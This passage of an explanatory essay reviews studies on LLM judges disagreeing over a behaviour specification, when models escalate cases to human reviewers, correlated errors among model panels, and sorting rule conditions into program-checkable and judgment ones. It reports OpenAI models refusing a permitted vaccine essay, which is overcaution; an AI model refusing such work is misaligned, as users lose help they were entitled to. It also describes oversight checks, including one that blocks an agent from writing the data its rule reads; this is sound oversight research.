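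Some disagreement may also be harmless. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, and some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the replies complied with the document. Zhang and colleagues think the document lacks detail here because it doesn't distinguish the more helpful replies from the bare refusals, but a developer could also have left that choice open on purpose.

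Models can agree with each other and still violate their specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the specification, they should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, so the researchers count the refusal as a violation. An overseer could have predicted the refusal from the models' past behaviour but not from reading the specification.

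### Three judges, one document

The three judges often disagreed, even though each had the full specification. Of 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the replies, or 72.3 per cent on average. Judges who flagged replies at random at these rates would agree about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, is (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which is usually called moderate agreement.

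Claude was stricter than o3, but that does not fully explain their disagreement, so the developer could not correct for it just by raising Claude's threshold. The two models disagreed on 32.5 per cent of the replies, and Claude's flagging rate was 12.6 percentage points higher. Claude alone therefore flagged about 22.5 per cent of the replies, and o3 alone flagged about 10 per cent.

The researchers read the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the reply because everything in it was correct. Claude flagged it because leaving out two established theories goes against the document's emphasis on factual accuracy. The same question about omission makes "deceptive" hard to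 label. In another case, a model gave a made-up example of how a bank might assess loans. Claude passed it as educational, but o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer that the model is not a licensed financial adviser.

Zhang and colleagues did not have people judge the same replies. Three careful people might have scored no higher than 0.42, so we can't tell whether that is low for this document.

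### Would examples, precedents or tighter wording help?

Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit coverage of edge cases, and suggest using the judges' disagreements to find where the text needs them. They didn't test a revised text, so the evidence that such changes work comes from other tasks.

The best support for tighter wording is the experiment on political texts described earlier, in which explicit rules for mixed cases more than doubled agreement among three researchers. But two small models did worse with the longer instructions, so extra detail can be too much for weaker models. It can also be redundant. When Chun and Elkins removed the explicit rule that personal stories don't count, the effect of the stories changed by less than 1 percentage point.

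Purushothama and colleagues report that in an older experiment on the insurance scenarios, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, overestimated how much people agree, and that putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. However, an example helps with a new case only if the reader can tell that the two are alike. OpenAI's specification contains an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. Zhang and colleagues consider the vaccine essay directly analogous, but someone could object that a business plan for a harmful product needn't contain false claims, whereas the essay would. The example leaves open which features of the tobacco case should carry over to other cases.

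Courts have relied on precedents for centuries, and they face the same difficulty. Purushothama and colleagues mention work by Luo and colleagues, who had models read earlier decisions and explain how courts had interpreted a term. The explanations were about as good as those of human experts, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether the models would give the same explanation after a change in the prompt. The models were also summarizing interpretations that courts had already settled on, whereas the vehicle rule is hard to apply in cases where no court has ruled yet.

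Ranking the principles might also help, since many of the conflicts are between two good ones. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values taken from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each model to choose between pairs of values in the abstract, turned its answers into a ranking and put that ranking in its instructions. The model then chose between two actions in each of many concrete dilemmas. Adding the ranking did not reliably make the models' choices more consistent with it. A few models followed the ranking somewhat more closely when it was in their instructions, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models.

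The improvement may depend on the number of values. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values but by only about 4 per cent with six. A ranking also leaves out information that the dilemmas require. For example, ranking truthfulness above privacy doesn't settle whether avoiding a trivial lie is worth a serious breach of privacy. The researchers put the ranking in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on it.

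In the same study, when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions instead of having to choose, they did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and some did so every time. Leaving those answers out of the rankings made them better predictors of the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so very often, and the correlation fell to around zero or below because so few choices remained. A developer could therefore predict a model's choices fairly well from its clear preferences, as long as the model has to choose.

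A developer could test the recommendations directly with little effort by taking the passages on which the three judges disagree and adding a definition to some, an example to others and an equally long but irrelevant sentence to the rest. The judges would then assess replies to new scenarios. The irrelevant sentences would show how much the judgements shift when the text changes at all. If kappa rose only for scenarios that closely resemble the added example, the example would have settled one case without making the principle clearer. A group of people should judge the same replies, since the three models could come to agree on a reading that hardly anyone shares.

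## Deciding which cases need a human judgement

Developers usually send doubtful cases to a person. A hate-speech filter, for example, removes clearly hateful posts, passes clearly harmless ones and queues the rest for moderators. The system therefore has to recognise which posts need a moderator, and that category also has a fuzzy boundary.

### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the choice as a comparison of two costs. Suppose that a human review costs c_r, a wrong verdict costs c_w, and the model's verdict is right with probability p. Acting on the verdict then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating the case, which means handing it to a person, always costs c_r. Escalating is cheaper if

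(1 − p) × c_w > c_r, or equivalently p < 1 − c_r/c_w

If avoiding one wrong verdict is worth five human reviews, the system should send a case to a human whenever p, the probability that its own verdict is correct, is below 0.8. If it is worth 100 reviews, the threshold is 0.99.

In the earlier example of two Gaussians, a threshold of 0.8 means escalating every item the model gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. These items lie within ln(4)/4, or about 0.35, of the boundary. The table shows the results if reviewers make no mistakes, with the total cost given as a multiple of the cost of one review. The second row uses the same probabilities, but with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

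| Inputs | Escalated | Errors before | Errors after | Cost per 100 items, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 4% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 11 and 9 |
| Evenly between −1 and 1 | 35% | 17% | 5% | 84 and 60 |

Both rows use the same model and rule, but the second needs almost nine times as many reviewers. If users learned to write posts that stay just inside a platform's rules, its traffic would shift from the first row towards the second.

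The rule also needs an accurate p. A model that overestimates p by 0.1 behaves as if the threshold were 0.7, and one that underestimates p by 0.1 behaves as if the threshold were 0.9. In the Gaussian case, these errors raise the total cost by only 4 and 9 per cent respectively, because few items lie near either threshold. Larger errors, or more inputs near the boundary, would raise it more.

The assumption that reviewers are perfect is harder to defend for fuzzy concepts. If reviewers are wrong with probability e, the threshold falls to 1 − e − c_r/c_w. If 60 per cent of people would call a post hateful, and the majority's answer counts as right, a moderator picked at random will be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so e is 0.4 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A calibrated model choosing between two labels is always at least 50 per cent sure of its choice, so under this rule the post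 should never go to a moderator. One more opinion doesn't settle an absolute borderline case, but it may still be worth sending such posts to the people who write the policy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest.

Human checking also adds up when one document requires many verdicts. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), one model's accuracy rose to 99.3 per cent when a person checked every answer with a probability below 0.95, but that meant checking 40 per cent of the answers. Each report came with 25 questions, and at every threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89 per cent of the reports had at least one answer to check. If answers fell below the threshold independently, an 8.5 per cent chance for each would be enough to produce that figure. A hospital that pays for each report a doctor opens would therefore save very little.

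### Do models know when to hand over?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested when eight models choose to escalate. The models had to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether crowdworkers called a comment toxic. Each prompt contained a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases.

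This implicit threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, although both come from OpenAI. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 per cent, so on the fitted line they would escalate more than half of their cases even if their predictions were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't mention costs. But an operator who replaced one model with another could greatly change the number of human reviews without meaning to.

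Telling a model how heavily a wrong verdict counted against a review helped most if the model could also reason before answering. When a wrong verdict counted as much as four reviews, GPT-5-mini made the better choice by that measure 65 per cent of the time without this information and 87 per cent with both it and more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62 to 79 per cent with both, but hardly at all with either alone.

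Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions gave nearly perfect decisions, even for a task that was not in the training data. However, a hint gave the accuracy, so the model only had to read a number and do a short calculation. Without the hint, about 84 per cent of decisions were correct overall, and between 48 and 68 per cent were correct when a wrong verdict was counted as equal to four reviews. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75 and 85 per cent. It had not learned to estimate p, which is the difficult part.

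A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence is far off for some groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 per cent, and its true accuracy was 78 per cent. But the estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of possibly toxic comments.

Other researchers test abstention, in which a model declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Larger models were not better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made models' answers more accurate but made the models worse at abstaining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju saw something similar in Qwen3.5-9B, which predicted better but escalated less when it reasoned without knowing the costs. The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are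 now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the harm may depend on what the training rewards and isn't inherent in reasoning.

Developers can also train a model to defer by making deferral one of its labels. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small BERT model to answer "yes", "no" or "to be decided". On 44,597 test items, the model did worst on deferral. Of the 14,064 items it should have deferred, it answered "yes" to 1,729, with an average confidence of 0.74, and "no" to 1,143, with an average confidence of 0.67. An operator could catch many of these errors by also sending low-confidence answers for human review, but reviewers would then have to check many correct answers too.

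Most of the evidence on learned abstention concerns missing information. Chandrasekaran's deferral label comes mainly from pairs of sentences in which the first doesn't establish whether the second is true. For example, a manager who approved one new project may or may not have approved them all. The meaning of "all" is clear here, so a model could learn this kind of deferral perfectly and still be overconfident about whether a remark is hateful.

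### Flagging verdicts that small changes would alter

An operator can check how easily a model's verdict changes, instead of relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) vary both the model and the input. They train 25 decision trees, simple classifiers that apply a series of tests to an item, each on a different random resample of the data. For every new item, they create 99 slightly altered copies by moving its feature values part of the way towards those of similar training items. Each tree classifies all 100 versions, giving 2,500 verdicts per item.

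One score measures how closely the trees' labels match each other across these versions, and another measures how consistently each tree labels them. The two Gaussian models with boundaries at 0 and 0.2 show why both scores are useful. Suppose an item lies at 0.1 and the permitted changes are no larger than 0.05. Each model labels every version the same way, but the two models give opposite labels. If both boundaries were at 0.1, the models' labels would match, but each model's label would change within the permitted range. More labelled examples might settle where the boundary belongs in the first case, but in the second the models already have the same boundary and the item lies on it.

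The trees were right on 91 per cent of items with high scores on both measures, but their accuracy was close to chance on the others. Singh and colleagues also ranked items by the two scores and measured how accuracy rose as they set aside the most doubtful ones. Their ranking did slightly better than counting how many trees disagree about the original item, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count needs only 25 predictions per item, and the other 2,475 used for the two scores mainly help to explain why an item is doubtful.

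The method has only been shown to work with decision trees, on tables of measurements and small images of digits. To apply it to a chatbot, someone would have to decide which rewordings of a request are small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. Such small changes are easy to identify in a credit score but harder to identify in a joke, where one word can change the meaning.

### Models that make the same mistakes

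Checks based on disagreement between models fail when all the models give the same wrong verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority label.

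If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Some of these errors are only minority opinions, because a model that sides with 49 people against 51 counts as wrong. But even on pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

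All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. An operator who sent people every pair on which the models disagreed would catch about 90 per cent of the panel's errors, but people would have to judge 68 per cent of the pairs. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided people. Disagreement among the models had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people, so it is a weak guide to which cases people find doubtful.

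Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three carried as much information as 1.4 independent judges, while ten judges built from five older open-weight models carried as much as 3.5.

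If two leading models are each wrong on 8 per cent of items, the correlation between their errors means that both are wrong on about 4.8 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. Checking the first model against the second therefore exposes only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes. Errors of the leading models and the open-weight ones had a correlation of just 0.07, so pairing one of each should expose more, roughly 55 per cent. But the open-weight model is wrong on about a third of items, so the two would disagree on 35 per cent of all items, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for two leading models. The operator would have to review about five times as many cases.

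Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 models to check labels for products in online shops. Together they provided only as much information as 2.6 independent judges would, but the panel did better than any single model. A panel's verdict may therefore be good, but a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. Operators could measure how often people disagree with unanimous verdicts by sending them a random sample of these along with the disputed ones.

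### Which conditions need a judge?

An operator can also sort a rule's conditions, before any cases arrive, into those a program can check and those that need judgement. Suppose a firm has to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is "material". An AI agent that must follow thousands of rules written by others might have to do this sorting itself. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do it.

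The study uses 832 conditions: 200 clear cases from two standard test sets; 231 from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a regulator of American brokers; 73 from the rules of a working credit agent; and 328 synthetic ones. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled each condition as "decidable" or "judgment". A condition is decidable if a fixed procedure applied to stated facts gives the exact answer, without interpretation or weighing of degrees. Rhodes repeated the labelling with different instructions and reworded conditions, collecting about 22,000 labels in all.

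Agreement was almost perfect on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 for every pair of models. On regulatory text, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the four models were not unanimous on 65 per cent of the conditions from the AI Act and 52 per cent of those from FINRA. They also made different kinds of mistakes. Calling a judgment condition decidable is the more dangerous one, because a program then certifies something that nobody has assessed. The opposite mistake only wastes a review. (Some of the figures below follow from others in the paper.)

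| Model | Regulatory text: judgment called decidable | Regulatory text: decidable called judgment | Agent rules: judgment called decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". An operator who chose GPT-4o for its caution on regulatory text would therefore have the least cautious model applying these rules.

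The models may understand the distinction similarly despite the low kappas. GPT-4o called 41 of the regulatory conditions decidable and Llama called 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. Their kappa was 0.20, but the highest possible with those totals was 0.23. The two models seem to rank the conditions in much the same way and to differ mainly in their cut-offs. An operator with some labelled examples could adjust for that, but would need new examples for each kind of rule because the cut-offs vary between them.

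Rhodes also tested whether the models keep their labels when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One method wrapped each condition in a neutral standard phrase, and the other had a separate model paraphrase it. The table shows how often each model reversed its label, first on conditions where the four models had disagreed and then on those where they had agreed.

| Model | Standard phrases | Paraphrases |
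|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% and 5% | 28% and 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% and 7% | 15% and 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% and 10% | 25% and 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% and 27% | 16% and 10% |

Opus was clearly less stable on the disputed conditions under both methods, and GPT-4o was under the first. Rhodes writes that every model becomes unstable under at least one method, but Llama's small difference under paraphrasing could be due to chance.

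Rhodes, the study's only author, works at a company called Confidential Core AI. Another language model provided the correct labels for the regulatory text, although the kappas and reversal rates don't depend on them. The four models are old, and the Sonnet version is no longer available. In a later test, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 classified 92 per cent of the agent's judgment conditions as decidable, but Rhodes tested none of the leading models of 2026.

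### A longer rubric

The disagreement might have come from vague instructions, so Rhodes wrote longer ones with a decision procedure, five rules for boundary cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions without a unanimous label fell from 65 to 34 per cent for the AI Act and from 52 to 32 per cent for FINRA, but stayed at 33 per cent for the agent's rules.

Accuracy improved much less than agreement. On the 71 regulatory conditions that became unanimous under the longer instructions, the models' shared label was correct for 58 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the majority label under the short instructions, a difference of only six conditions. Labelling all 71 decidable would have been correct for 75 per cent. The longer instructions had mostly made the models more likely to label a condition as judgment, and 29 of their 30 shared mistakes were decidable conditions labelled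 that way.

Replacing the eight examples with eight equally correct ones produced a partly different set of newly unanimous conditions, and the shared label was correct on 76 per cent of them. Judging such instructions by agreement alone would have missed this difference.

### Is the disagreement a form of humility?

Rhodes gives four reasons to reject the view that the models are right to disagree because the conditions really are borderline. The models give confident, contradictory answers instead of hedging, each leans in its own direction, the problem is confined to the middle cases, and models reverse their answers when the wording changes.

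None of these arguments rules out a fuzzy boundary. The instructions forbade hedging, so the labels don't show whether a model was 51 or 99 per cent sure. The models leaned different ways, but Huang found that people also apply vague words with different cut-offs, and the overlap between GPT-4o's and Llama's choices fits that pattern. Any fuzzy concept would produce trouble confined to the middle cases. People also commonly reverse their judgements on borderline cases, so Rhodes is wrong to assume that real vagueness would leave each model's labels stable.

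But a model would have to signal its doubt to show humility, and the experiment gave the models no way to do so. A better test would let them answer "unclear" or give a probability, and compare the results with labels from a group of people. Rhodes had only one person label 53 whole FINRA rules. The models' kappas on these were again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all four leaned towards caution. One person's labels can't show whether people would have disagreed on the same rules.

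Rhodes concedes that some conditions have no correct label and argues that this is a further reason not to rely on one model's answer. That conclusion holds whether or not a condition has a correct label, because a single model may mislabel a decidable condition, and forcing it to label a borderline one hides the fact that the condition is borderline.

### Testing the program instead of the label

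Rhodes's proposed remedy, COVER, first identifies the conditions that all four models call decidable. On regulatory text, the models were right about 97 per cent of these, but found only 21 per cent of all the decidable conditions. On the agent's rules, all four models called 41 conditions decidable and were wrong about 7 of them.

In the second stage, a model writes a small program to check the condition, and the program has to pass four tests. It can't hand the whole question back to a model. It may read only data that the agent can't write, so a rule about customer consent fails if the agent fills in the consent field. Its result has to change when the relevant data change, and stay the same when only the wording of the record changes. If the program fails any of these tests, the condition goes to a judge.

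An earlier version accepted a program if its verdicts matched those of a reference model. That didn't work, because a program can reproduce a model's judgements of whether a disclosure is adequate even when adequacy can't be decided exactly. Programs that had matched the reference model more often also matched it more often on new cases, but their conditions were not consistently more likely to be decidable.

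For the agent's rules, COVER let programs handle 20 of the 73 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Unanimity alone would have let them handle 41. COVER's extra tests therefore cut the number of conditions handled by programs by about half. They didn't measurably improve the choice of conditions, since 20 drawn at random from those 41 would contain 3.4 mistakes on average. The programs ran only on 36 synthetic records.

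The number of mistakes itself depends on a borderline decision about whether mixed conditions, which need both a program and a judge, count as judgment. Rhodes counts 24 of the credit agent's conditions as judgment, and the agent's rules prescribe both a program and a judge for 20 of them. Opus called only one of the other four decidable, so at least six of the seven unanimous mistakes must be mixed conditions. If mixed conditions counted as decidable, the models' unanimous choices would have been right at least 40 times out of 41. Rhodes's count is safer, because a program alone would leave part of each mixed condition unchecked. An operator could instead label the parts of a mixed condition separately, so that a program checks the exact part and only the rest goes to a person.
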